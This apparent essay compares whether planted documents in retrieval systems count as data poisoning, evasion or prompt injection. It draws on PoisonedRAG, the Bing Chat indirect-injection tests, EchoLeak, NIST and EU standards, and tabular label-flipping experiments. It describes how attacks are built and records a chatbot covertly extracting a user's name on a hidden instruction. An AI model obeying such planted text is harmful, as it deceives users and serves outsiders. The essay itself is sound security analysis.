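Before the attack, "spam" has 2 of 8 points, or 25%. Afterwards it has 7 of 13, or 54%, and the prediction flips. The planted example holds a majority only together with the two genuine spam messages. If it had been labeled "honest", the share for "spam" would have fallen to 15%. Close matches count for more in standard attention than they do here. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that standard attention corresponds to a similarity measure that grows exponentially with the inner product.

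Han and colleagues looked for this vote in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, while it classified the sentiment of film reviews. Much of the model's attention to the examples went to their labels. The researchers then calculated an average of the labels, weighted by the attention each received from a single head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, this average matched the model's prediction up to 89.2% of the time.

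That is a correlation, but there is also evidence from intervention. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, gave models examples with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", so that the models could not infer the answer from a label's ordinary meaning. Intervening in 1% of the attention heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. When a prediction changed from "foo" to "bar", the attention of these heads had shifted from the "foo" positions to the "bar" positions.

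The vote is still an incomplete description. Its result doesn't depend on the order of the examples, whereas real models are sensitive to order. It also doesn't explain why models often perform well with random labels, which should ruin a vote. Han and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suggest that models also use other cues in the prompt.

Some models do vote by design. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, predicts the label of a table row from labelled rows in its context, without training on that table. Its last step gives each context row a weight and adds up the weights for each label. Alparslan replaced one context row with a copy of the row to be predicted, but with the wrong label. Where this flipped the prediction, the wrong label's share of the vote rose from 11% to about 76% on average. Of those 76 percentage points, the planted row supplied 31, and genuine rows that already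 had that label supplied 45.

In the spam example, adding the planted message reduced the genuine spam messages' share of the vote from 25% to 15%. In TabPFN, the share of the corresponding rows rose about fourfold. The planted row therefore added its own vote and also changed how heavily the model relied on the other rows. Alparslan compares it to a catalyst. Counting votes with fixed weights can thus underestimate the effect of one false example.

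### Who calls it poisoning

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, call it data poisoning when an attacker alters the examples from which a model learns in context. Their attacker controls part of a pool of labelled examples but doesn't know which model will use them or on what questions. The attacker keeps the labels but slightly changes the inputs by replacing words with synonyms, changing single characters, or adding a few tokens at the end. To choose these changes, the attacker looks for those that most distort the internal states of a substitute model. The aim is to lower overall accuracy, as in availability poisoning, and GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 10%.

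He and colleagues mention RAG as a setting for such attacks, giving the example of someone tampering with stored reviews of a brand. But the system they have in mind retrieves labelled examples, and their standard set-up picks these at random. They also concede that traditional poisoning methods exploit the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, while in-context learning has no explicit objective to exploit. The attacker therefore needs new methods, even if the attack can still be called data poisoning.

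Alparslan classifies his attack as targeted poisoning in NIST's sense, on the grounds that the context "takes the place of the training data". In his view, the model reasons soundly from forged evidence. He considers the timing new but the kind of vulnerability old, since models trained on the same planted rows also flipped, though at very different rates. He still thinks the timing matters, because an attacker who can write to a live table can wait until the target is known and delete the planted row after the prediction.

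Alparslan is also more cautious about the law than about the terminology, and leaves open whether context rows are training data or input data under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines training data as data used to fit the parameters that a system learns, and input data as what the system uses to produce an output. Context rows look like input data because they fit no parameters, but they also supply the observations from which the model infers, as training data do.

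Catalogues for security practitioners also use the word "poisoning". OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes "Data and Model Poisoning" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, with a separate entry for "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", which covers retrieval. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists "RAG Poisoning" as a technique. These names are weak evidence for the first view, because people can adopt them to help practitioners find the right entry without holding any theory of how models use their context.

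The name of the best-known attack doesn't settle whether it is data poisoning. *PoisonedRAG* has "poisoned" in its title, but it distinguishes its attacks from earlier data poisoning and states that they "do not poison the training dataset" of a language model or a retriever. It presents this as an advantage for the attacker, because it is hard to tamper with a model that a company such as Meta or Google has trained. A supporter of the first view can accept all of this as a statement about D₀. The disagreement is about whether D is also training data.

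### Can prose be training data?

Most of the evidence for the three theories comes from labelled examples or numbers, and much of it from small models, whereas retrieved documents are usually prose. When a model reads that the museum opens at 2 p.m., it may treat the sentence as testimony, a report that it can accept or reject. A regression can't assess whether its data points are true in this way. If the model does treat documents as testimony, a false one seems to deceive it rather than corrupt its training, just as a stranger who gives false directions deceives the person who asked.

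One reply is that a language model's training data are mostly testimony too. D₀ consists largely of web pages, articles and books, in which people make claims that may be false. Suppose an attacker publishes a page with a false opening time. If the page counts as poisoned data when a developer collects it for training, being prose can't disqualify it when a retriever selects it.

The Bayesian theory also fits prose better than the objection implies. Xie and colleagues begin with whole documents, and a list of labelled examples is unnatural input for the model. They found that longer examples improve predictions, because the text of an example carries information in addition to its label. The theory can also account for doubt, since one of the model's hypotheses could be that a page is unreliable. The objection still applies to the other two theories, which depend on pairs of inputs and labels.

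Some planted documents come close to being such pairs anyway. The black-box texts in *PoisonedRAG* put the target question in front of the false passage, which makes them much like Alparslan's copied row with its wrong label. The question is there mainly to help the text get retrieved, so the resemblance is partly a coincidence.

But the Bayesian reply applies to any text that shifts a model's predictions, including the user's own question. If a user adds "I mean the railway museum", this changes what the model infers about the task, just as a document does. Few people would call a misleading question data poisoning. Theories of in-context learning are therefore not enough on their own to determine which part of the context is the dataset and which part is the new case.

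To draw that line, a supporter has to point to the knowledge base. Like a training set, it is a stored collection that other people wrote in advance and that the system uses for many different questions. Data poisoning would then mean corrupting a stored collection from which a system learns, no matter when the learning happens. That definition covers both BadNets and *PoisonedRAG*, and it excludes the spammer who only rewords a message.

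## Second view: the model is fixed and only its input is hostile

On the second view, planting a document is evasion, because it makes a finished model err by changing only its input. In M(q, R(q; D)), the attacker changes the input to M, while the weights of M stay the same throughout the attack. Calling the document poisoned training data would mean stretching the idea of training to cover what a model does with its context.

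Removing the document shows whether the fault is in the model or its input. If the museum deletes the page with the false opening time, the next visitor who asks gets "10" again from the same model. If a developer had trained the model on that page, deleting it from the dataset would change nothing until someone retrained the model. Zhao and colleagues write that poisoning embeds faults that "persist across deployments". A second museum using the same model with its own documents would inherit a fault in the weights, but not the planted page.

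The attacker's task also looks more like the evader's. To make a trained model give the answer a in a target case x, a poisoner looks for

D′ such that f(x; A(D′)) = a,

and an evader looks for

x′ such that f(x′; θ) = a,

where θ stands for the finished model's weights. The first problem contains a training run, A, so the poisoner has to anticipate how training will respond to each candidate dataset. Zhao and colleagues list this kind of nested, or "bilevel", optimisation among the main methods of poisoning. The problem that *PoisonedRAG* sets out contains no training run. The attacker tries a passage on a finished model and sees at once whether it works.

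Someone who accepts von Oswald and colleagues' theory could answer that training still happens, but inside M's forward pass. If so, it would happen with every input to such a model, including an ordinary evader's.

### An adversarial example for the retriever

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that a trained model makes a mistake on it. With images, the attacker works out which pixel changes push the classifier towards the wrong class. In a retriever, the model is the document encoder, the input is a passage, and the mistake is placing the passage close to a question that has little to do with it.

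The museum example shows how an attacker can do this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoder adds up a vector for each word on a page. The attacker's draft, "Season opening: 2 p.m.", has the vector (0.5, 0.3). It scores 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57 against the question's vector, (0.9, 0.4). The café page scores 0.71, so with k = 2 the draft stays out of the context. The word "season" has the vector (0.1, 0.2) and contributes 0.17 of the draft's score. "Sunday", with (0.5, 0.4), would contribute 0.61. If the attacker replaces "season" with "Sunday", the draft's score rises to 1.01, above the genuine page's 0.92.

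This is the spammer's trick of adding "meeting" to a message, except that the question determines how much each word counts. Real encoders don't simply add up words, so an attacker who has the encoder's parameters uses gradients to estimate which word swap would raise the score most, makes that swap, and repeats. The encoder and the question stay the same throughout.

Zhong and colleagues' optimised gibberish is a clearer example of hostile input than the swap to "Sunday", which one could call ordinary search-engine optimisation because it also makes the page look more relevant to a human reader. The gibberish filled nearly all of the top five places in the *PoisonedRAG* experiments. A retriever that ranks such a string above real answers has made a mistake in the same sense as a classifier that misclassifies a stop sign.

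This view fits less well when the attacker copies the question in front of a false passage. A retriever is meant to find pages that address the user's question and offer an answer, so it is arguably working as intended when it ranks this one highly. The timing is also odd, because the encoder usually processes a document when the operator adds it to the index, which may be months before anyone asks the target question. By then, the hostile input has already affected the encoder's output, which is stored in the index.

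It is less clear that the language model makes a mistake. A stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, so a classifier that labels it as something else is wrong. But a language model that is given a page stating "the museum opens at 2 p.m." and answers "2 p.m." has interpreted the page correctly. A supporter of the evasion view can reply that the user asked about the museum, which still opens at 10. Whether the model has made a mistake therefore depends on whether it is supposed to answer truthfully or to report what the documents state. Many operators adopt RAG because they want the model's answers to follow their documents.

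### The EU AI Act and its draft standard

The wording of the EU's AI Act favours the evasion view. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its fifth paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures against several kinds of attack "where appropriate". The paragraph uses "data poisoning" for attempts to manipulate "the training data set". It separately lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" as "adversarial examples or model evasion".

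Retrieval doesn't fit a model's parameters, so the Act's definition of training data hardly covers retrieved documents. Its definition of input data, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes data "directly acquired by" a system, which is a good description of the pages a retriever fetches. If a developer fine-tunes the retriever on the knowledge base, the same pages also become training data. Nolte and colleagues (2025) use a similar division in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, tracing unwanted changes in a model's output to the model itself, its input data or its training data.

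However, the draft European standard for Article 15(5), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), defines a data poisoning attack as one that manipulates the data used to train a model, "including poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". A planted page fits the second half of this definition but not the first, since no one has trained the model on it. The draft's scope clause repeats the Act's narrower wording about the training dataset. The wider definition also overlaps with the draft's entry for model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. A planted page that contains instructions also falls under indirect prompt injection, for which the draft explicitly mentions retrieved information.

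The drafters cite a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 as the source of their poisoning definition. The phrase about retrieval is not among the changes they list, so it presumably comes from the international text. ISO (2026) lists that standard as under publication in October. In its public summary, ISO describes a more conventional route to poisoning, in which a continuously learning system later trains on inputs it received in operation.

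The European wording may still change. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July, according to the German standards institute DIN (2026). For now, the wording is the clearest official support for the first view, but it fits poorly with the law it is supposed to implement.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has taken the opposite position, at least for planted instructions. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports that the agency uses the term "evasion attacks" for malicious instructions in websites, emails and code files. This choice may partly reflect the guide's audience, which Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* describes as developers and IT managers who run a pre-trained model. They can control what the model reads, but they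 can't clean the data another company trained it on.

Other standard-setters use neither label for such instructions. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the European telecommunications standards body ETSI lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as separate risks in its standard EN 304 223. A page that contains a false claim but no instruction doesn't clearly fit either category.

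### Attacks through the input interface

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sort attacks on language models by the access they require. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, then reduced the attacks to 2,521 distinct groups. Their taxonomy covers only "inference-time" attacks, which an attacker carries out through a deployed model's input interface, without access to its weights or training. They cite Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper on evasion, among others, for this definition. They exclude data poisoning because it requires a fundamentally different threat model, and they set aside 414 types of training-phase attack.

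By this criterion, planting a document is an inference-time attack, because the attacker never touches the training pipeline and the page reaches the model through its context. Iyer and colleagues' own examples of indirect injection include a "poisoned RAG document" that tells the model to reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. They also cite AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases, as injection through data sources, despite its name.

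They also provide some indirect evidence about *PoisonedRAG*. To check how many attacks their extraction had missed, an expert read 13 of the papers and counted 85 attacks, of which the extraction had found 76. *PoisonedRAG* was one of the nine it missed. The language model had been instructed to reject data poisoning, so counting *PoisonedRAG* as a miss suggests that the expert did not consider it data poisoning.

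But the taxonomy has no obvious place for the attack in *PoisonedRAG*. Iyer and colleagues list four aims for an attacker: getting harmful output past the model's safety training, hijacking the system's actions, extracting information, and disrupting the service. A wrong opening time is none of these, unless one counts any loss of accuracy as disruption. Of their 49 types of indirect injection, 45 aim at hijacking and four at disruption. They also left out attacks on neural rankers, which order search results, because the target isn't a language model, so the part of the attack that best fits the definition of evasion falls outside their taxonomy.

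### An honest question and a shared page

In the usual picture of evasion, the attacker submits the hostile input, as when a spammer writes the message that a filter has to judge. In a RAG attack, the user asks an honest question, but a third party has altered data that many users share. This looks a lot like contaminating a common dataset, because one page can mislead everyone who asks about Sunday hours for as long as it stays in the index.

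Yet some standard examples of evasion share these features. When Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on road signs, the attack didn't depend on the driver doing anything wrong. On a real street, every passing car would encounter the stickers until someone removed them. Evasion can also target many inputs at once. A universal perturbation works on most images, much as each of Geng and colleagues' planted texts works for a whole group of questions. According to the summary of the BSI's guide in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the attacker's position and the entry point into the system also vary from one evasion attack to another.

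These replies deal with who attacks and for how long, but the road sign and the planted page still differ. The sign is what the model has to classify, while the page is evidence for answering the user's question q, which nobody has altered. Calling the attack evasion means treating the question and the documents as a single input, x = (q, C), which is reasonable because the model receives them together. But then everything in the context counts as input, including the labelled rows that TabPFN uses to classify a new one. Alparslan's planted row would therefore be evasion too, although it does what a mislabelled training example does.

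The argument from unchanged weights and easy removal would also classify some data poisoning as evasion. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new case the label of the stored examples closest to it. It has no weights for an attacker to change, and deleting a mislabelled example immediately ends the harm it causes. Adding such an example is still data poisoning, because the stored examples are the classifier's training data.

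A supporter of the evasion view can reply that M, unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, can do a lot without the stored collection, because it learned many facts in training and may disregard a document that contradicts them. This reply is fair for questions about famous people, but much weaker for questions about the opening hours of a small museum, where M has little to go on except what the retriever returns.

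### What the label changes for a provider

For a provider of a high-risk system, it probably makes little difference under Article 15(5) whether planted documents count as poisoning or as hostile inputs. The same duty to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks applies to both. The paragraph also opens with a broader requirement of resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

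The word "unauthorised" may be harder to apply, because people need no permission to publish a false page on their own website, and an employee may be allowed to upload files to the company's store. The sensible reading is that they lack authority to manipulate the system's answers, but a provider's lawyers could dispute this.

The label could matter more for the choice of safeguards. CEN-CENELEC's draft has separate clauses for measures against data poisoning and against adversarial attacks, and it also separates the tests. Once the EU officially publishes the reference to a harmonised standard, providers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The definition of poisoning in the final text could therefore affect which tests a provider runs on a knowledge base.

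Elsewhere in the Act, the distinction between training data and input data affects who is responsible. Article 10 sets quality requirements for the datasets that providers use for training, validation and testing. Article 26 makes deployers, the organisations that use a system, responsible for the relevance of input data they control. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system and fills the system's knowledge base with its own files. If those files are input data, the bank is responsible for much of the vetting. If they were training data, the supplier would find it harder to leave that vetting to the bank.

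## Third view: the system fails to separate data from instructions

The poisoning and evasion views differ on whether a model learns from a planted document, but both treat the document mainly as information. It can also work as a command. Suppose a page about the museum contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to recommend a certain tour company, and a chatbot does so when a visitor asks about Sunday hours. The model followed an instruction, as developers train language models to do, but the instruction came from someone with no authority to give it. The page gave no false evidence that could have led the model to a wrong conclusion, and the model didn't misunderstand the page.

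On the third view, planted documents work because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text. Nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts the model should follow as instructions and which it should use only as information. The flaw is then in the system's design, and neither clean training data nor a model that understood every page perfectly would remove it.

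### Hidden instructions in a browser sidebar

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that the problem arises when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two.

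At first, researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone else puts instructions into material that an application will fetch while serving an innocent user.

Their main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. From a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, the chatbot could read the page the user had open. The researchers wrote instructions into HTML comments, which a browser doesn't display, on pages stored on their own computers. They planted nothing in public, to avoid harming other users. The Bing tests therefore show what can happen once planted instructions reach the context, but not how often a search would put them there. For attacks that depended on search results or emails, the researchers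 built imitation applications and supplied the content themselves.

In one Bing test, the hidden text contained an instruction to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans, their job and whether they wrote under their own name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link containing that name. None of these tactics appeared in the hidden text. In a mock email client, a planted message made the model forward it to the user's contacts, whose own assistants could then do the same.

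Another test is closer to *PoisonedRAG*. The planted text told Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and the chatbot did so. In *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker gets a false answer by planting a passage that supports it, whereas here the attacker planted an instruction to give one. The genuine sources about Einstein were unchanged. The chatbot even summarised one of them wrongly, though it summarised the same article correctly without the planted instruction. It is hard to describe this as learning from corrupted data.

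The experiments also suggest that Bing Chat's designers had focused its defenses on what users typed rather than on the web pages it read. It ended the conversation when a user typed a known kind of prompt for getting around its restrictions, but it followed a similar prompt that came from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible, but they didn't measure success rates, so their results provide little evidence of how reliable the attacks were. They report that their instructions often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. But a similar attack on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, worked much less well when the planted comment was part of a larger application.

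The researchers informed OpenAI and Microsoft, though they thought it unclear whether they had found a new vulnerability, since the ability of prompts to steer a model was already well known. They couldn't test Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents, because they had no access to it.

In June 2025, Microsoft published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, about a flaw of this kind in Copilot that security researchers had named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions, and Copilot might later retrieve the email while answering the employee's question. The advisory describes the flaw as a command injection that could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Command injection is an old category in software security, and Microsoft's use of it fits the third view better than the other two.

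### The comparison with SQL injection

In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also trace many attacks on deployed language models to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the museum's website lets visitors search for events by name, and a careless programmer builds each command by pasting the visitor's text into a template. Typing "Egypt" returns a list of events about Egypt, but a visitor who types the right piece of SQL can end the intended command early and add another, such as one that deletes the whole list. The usual remedy is a "parameterised" query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command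 before filling the gap, so it can only treat the text as a name to search for.

The NCSC thinks comparing prompt injection with SQL injection can mislead developers because language models have no equivalent remedy. According to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), protection against SQL injection depends on enforcing a clear separation of data from instructions, and prompt injection exploits a model's inability to tell them apart. An operator can put labels around a retrieved page, but the labels are also text that the model has to interpret. David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt.

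He therefore warns that developers may never fully eliminate this kind of vulnerability and should concentrate on reducing its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* adds that the agency wants developers to treat models as "confusable deputies". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. An email assistant becomes one if an outsider's message gets it to send out files that the outsider couldn't open.

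Instructions are also harder to identify in a document than in a database query. The museum's visitor guide may include an instruction for visitors to leave large bags in the lockers. If someone asks what to do with a suitcase, the model should repeat that instruction, but a filter that deleted every command from the retrieved pages would remove it. The system needs to recognise attempts to direct the model itself, and whether a passage is one depends on its meaning and context.

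A database keeps commands and values apart by following a rule in its code. A language model has at most a learned tendency to put its operator's instructions first, which weakens the claim that the flaw has nothing to do with learning. Vassilev and colleagues mention training that strengthens this tendency as one of the countermeasures. An attacker who finds a wording that defeats the tendency is doing much the same thing as someone who carries out an evasion attack.

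Some attackers use methods from evasion attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe Neural Exec, which uses optimisation to find strings that make a model carry out a planted instruction. These strings can still work after a RAG system has split a document into pieces and filtered them. Germany's BSI can therefore reasonably call planted instructions evasion, even if the lack of separate channels for data and instructions makes the attack possible.

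### How NIST classifies planted documents

The 2025 edition sorts attacks on generative systems partly by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires "training data control", the ability to insert or modify training examples. Indirect prompt injection requires resource control, which is control over what a model reads at run time. An attacker who only plants a document for retrieval has resource control but not training data control. The glossary also defines poisoning attacks as occurring at the training stage.

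Yet Vassilev and colleagues list "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection, with *PoisonedRAG* as the example. The same entry covers Phantom. NIST keeps the name that researchers had given these attacks but puts them in a class separate from data poisoning. Its classification also rules out the evasion view for these attacks, because its index lists evasion under predictive systems, such as image classifiers, and not under generative ones.

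The 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024, already matched data poisoning with training data control and indirect prompt injection with resource control. It had no entry for knowledge base poisoning, which is unsurprising because *PoisonedRAG* appeared only the following month. But the glossary definitions changed as well:

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A poisoning attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data | Essentially the same |
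| Prompt injection | Entering a prompt designed to bring about unintended or unauthorised actions | Exploiting the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party |
| Indirect prompt injection | Injecting instructions through text that the model takes in by another route, such as a web page | Prompt injection carried out through resource control |
| Knowledge base poisoning | No entry | A technique of indirect prompt injection |

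By the 2023 definition, a page that gives a false opening time and contains no instruction is not an indirect prompt injection. The attacker would have had resource control, but no class of attack would have covered this use of it. Even the disinformation attacks that Vassilev and colleagues discussed in 2023 mostly involve someone prompting a chatbot to mislead its users, and most of the examples in their discussion come from Greshake and colleagues.

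The 2025 definitions no longer mention instructions, so they can cover the false opening time. But the main text still describes resource control as a way to "inject system prompts" indirectly, and a false opening time is nothing like an operator's standing instructions. The 2025 edition doesn't explain why it includes *PoisonedRAG* in this class, so it is unclear whether the wording was changed to accommodate it.

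NIST's definitions don't support Alparslan's claim that his planted table rows are targeted poisoning under its taxonomy. The attacker's goal fits, but the definitions tie poisoning to the training stage, and his attacker acts after the models have been trained. He acknowledges that the attack resembles indirect prompt injection, which also uses data that the model reads only when it makes a prediction.

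But NIST offers him no better option. TabPFN is a predictive system, and NIST applies resource control and indirect prompt injection only to generative ones. Evasion fits poorly because the attacker doesn't change the row to be predicted. Alparslan therefore has to broaden an existing class, and poisoning needs the least broadening. The result is still odd because planting a false record in a company's database counts as indirect prompt injection if a language model retrieves the record but, on Alparslan's reading, as targeted poisoning if TabPFN does.

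### A false fact contains no instruction

The argument from mixed channels explains the tour company's page well, but it explains the false opening time much less well. Suppose a developer ensured that a model never obeyed anything in a retrieved document. A visitor asks when the museum opens on Sundays, and the retriever returns a page that gives the time as 2 p.m. The model could still answer "2 p.m.", because the operator built the system to answer questions from the content of retrieved documents.

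In SQL, too, separating data from commands does not prevent false answers. A parameterised query stops a visitor from injecting a command into the museum's database, but it does not stop an employee from entering the wrong opening time. Database administrators deal with that problem in other ways, such as restricting who can edit a table and recording changes.

Greshake and colleagues, who named indirect prompt injection, make a similar distinction. They discuss attackers who flood the internet with false claims to dominate chatbots' summaries, but they present this as a concern "beyond adversarial prompting". They also expect that a second model used to detect injected instructions might miss disinformation. They thus seem to have regarded plain false claims as a related but separate problem.

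A supporter of the third view might answer that the missing boundary is between trusted and untrusted text. The 2025 definition of prompt injection refers to untrusted input joined to a more trusted party's prompt, and a false claim is untrusted input just as a command is. If the system tracked who wrote each document, it could rely less on a stranger's page.

Marking documents by trust level makes sense when the sources differ in trustworthiness, such as the museum's own website and an anonymous forum, but it helps less when they are alike. Two editors of the same wiki may give different opening times for the museum, and both pages enter the context as documents from the same outside source. Marking both as untrusted signals that the model should not follow instructions in either page, but it doesn't indicate which time is right.

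The line between claims and commands is also blurred. A planted page might say that the museum changed its hours in spring and that older pages are out of date. This is grammatically a claim, and an honest museum might publish the same sentence, but it works as an instruction to disregard other documents. CorruptRAG's texts, which mention the correct answer as well as the false one, may benefit from a similar effect. Such cases make it hard to say exactly where indirect prompt injection ends, but the bare statement "the museum opens at 2 p.m." is still a claim.

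### Defining the class by the attacker's access

Another defence of NIST's classification is based only on what the attacker can do, whatever the document says. Someone who plants a false opening time and someone who plants a command both need to change text that the system will read at run time, and both need the retriever to select it. They can use the same wiki, web page or shared folder, and neither needs to touch the training data or the model. An operator can hinder both by controlling who may add documents and recording where each one came from. If a taxonomy is meant to show defenders which access to restrict, it makes sense to group the two attacks.

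This is probably the best justification for listing *PoisonedRAG* under indirect prompt injection. Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy follows the same principle.

If indirect prompt injection includes every hostile use of resource control, classifying an attack this way no longer explains why it works, and a developer can't infer that separating instructions from data will stop it. That separation might protect a model against the tour company's command but leave it just as exposed to the false opening time. The argument from mixed channels therefore supports a narrower class than the one NIST has adopted, and a supporter of the third view has to decide which class to defend.

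Access also doesn't separate training from retrieval as cleanly as the definitions suggest. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who buy lapsed web domains because a published training dataset lists pages on them, then replace those pages. Developers who later download the dataset train on the new content. A search engine may also index the pages, and a RAG system may retrieve them. Whether the same purchase and edits give the attackers training data control, resource control or both depends on how other people use the pages, which the attackers may never find out.

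## Does planted context act on a model as poisoned training data does?

If a model treats its context as training data, a false example should do similar damage whether it appears in the context or in the training set. Tables allow the cleanest test, because the same labelled rows can serve as context for one model and as training data for another. A label in a table is also either right or wrong, which avoids the question of whether the model read a sentence as a claim or an instruction. Experiments on language models are closer to RAG but harder to interpret, because few of them test the same false material both in context and in training.

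### One wrong copy in a table

Alparslan ran the table test on 30 public datasets with two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN. Each task had two possible labels, and the contexts contained 432 to 2,400 rows. For each target row, he replaced one to five randomly drawn context rows with exact copies of the target, each given the wrong label. He counted only targets that the model had classified correctly without an attack, about 1,300 for each model. Averaged over the datasets, one copy flipped 53% of these predictions in TabICL and 65% in TabPFN. Three copies flipped 94% and 97%.

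As a control, he put the same copies in the same places with the true label. These flipped only one target in the entire study, and one true copy corrected 79% of TabICL's earlier mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. The damage therefore comes from the false label, not the duplication. The attack hardly affected other rows. A standard 0-to-1 measure of how well a model separates the two classes changed by at most 0.001 on average. As with *PoisonedRAG*, an operator who watches only overall performance would miss the attack.

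The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset and model. In one dataset, a single copy flipped no predictions in either model. In another, three copies flipped 12% in TabICL and 100% in TabPFN.

Genuine evidence protected some targets. For 17 of them, the context already contained an exact duplicate with the true label, and a single wrong copy flipped none of these. Five wrong copies flipped a target only when it had three or fewer true duplicates. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in RAG systems, where attack success fell sharply when they added correct texts about the target questions.

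Alparslan concludes from these results that the models reason soundly from forged evidence. A faulty inference, he writes, would have no reason to follow the label, grow stronger with more copies, or give way to counter-evidence. But a learner that trusted near-duplicates far too much would also show all three behaviors. Whether one unverified row should outweigh everything else in the table depends on how often the table's labels are wrong, and the models are given no information about that beyond the table itself. The results show that the models use planted rows as evidence, but they are weaker support for the claim that the models give this evidence the right weight.

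### The same copy in a training set

Alparslan then trained three ordinary models on the altered rows, training each from scratch for every target. Two of them, a random forest and CatBoost, use decision trees. CatBoost builds its trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The third, logistic regression, fits a single weighted sum to the whole table. The figures below are the shares of correctly classified targets whose classification flipped.

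| Model | How it uses the rows | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Context | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | Context | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | Training | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | Training | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | Training | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

The trained models differ from one another far more than CatBoost differs from the two models that read the rows as context. Knowing whether a system trains on its data or reads them at prediction time is not enough to predict how it would respond to a wrong copy.

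The random forest's result follows almost entirely from its default settings. Each of its 100 trees trains on a random resample of the rows, and any given row appears in about 63% of such samples. The trees keep splitting until every leaf contains only one label. In a tree that trained on the planted copy, the target row must therefore land in the same leaf as the copy and receive the copy's label. About 63 of the 100 trees then vote for the wrong label, which is a majority. The 16 targets whose predictions one copy did not flip all had a genuine duplicate with the true label.

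Logistic regression is at the other extreme because it fits one boundary to all the rows, and a single row among hundreds or thousands hardly moves it. It was also the least accurate of the models when there was no attack, probably because the same boundary can't bend around individual rows.

The attack's average success rates against CatBoost and TabICL are almost identical, but it tends to succeed on different datasets. On two datasets, one copy flipped more than half of CatBoost's predictions and almost none of the context models'. On two others, it flipped at least half of the context models' predictions and at most a quarter of CatBoost's. Across all 30 datasets, the two context models tended to be vulnerable on the same ones, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be perfect agreement). CatBoost's ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 with TabICL's and 0.21 with TabPFN's. The context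 models therefore seem to share something that CatBoost lacks, even though an attacker would do about equally well against all three.

These comparisons have limits. Alparslan chose datasets on which both context models perform well, and he ran the trained models at their default settings. An exact copy is also the best case for an attacker exploiting similarity. A row that is only similar might show a clearer difference between the models.

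### Two routes to the wrong label

TabICL and TabPFN were about equally easy to mislead, but they form their predictions differently. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of TabPFN behaves as if it takes a weighted vote over the context rows, while TabICL behaves as if it averages its internal representations of the rows in each class and assigns the new row to the class with the nearer average. To check that TabPFN depends on the vote, they forced it to weight all rows equally in the layer where the vote appears. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what it would get by always guessing the most common label. When they applied one model's rule to the other's representations, accuracy dropped by 33 to 40 percentage points.

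In TabPFN, a single wrong copy usually needs votes from genuine rows of the wrong class to flip a prediction, but these rows matter less with more copies. Where three copies flipped a prediction, they held 72% of the vote on average and usually had enough to flip it without those rows, which held 24%.

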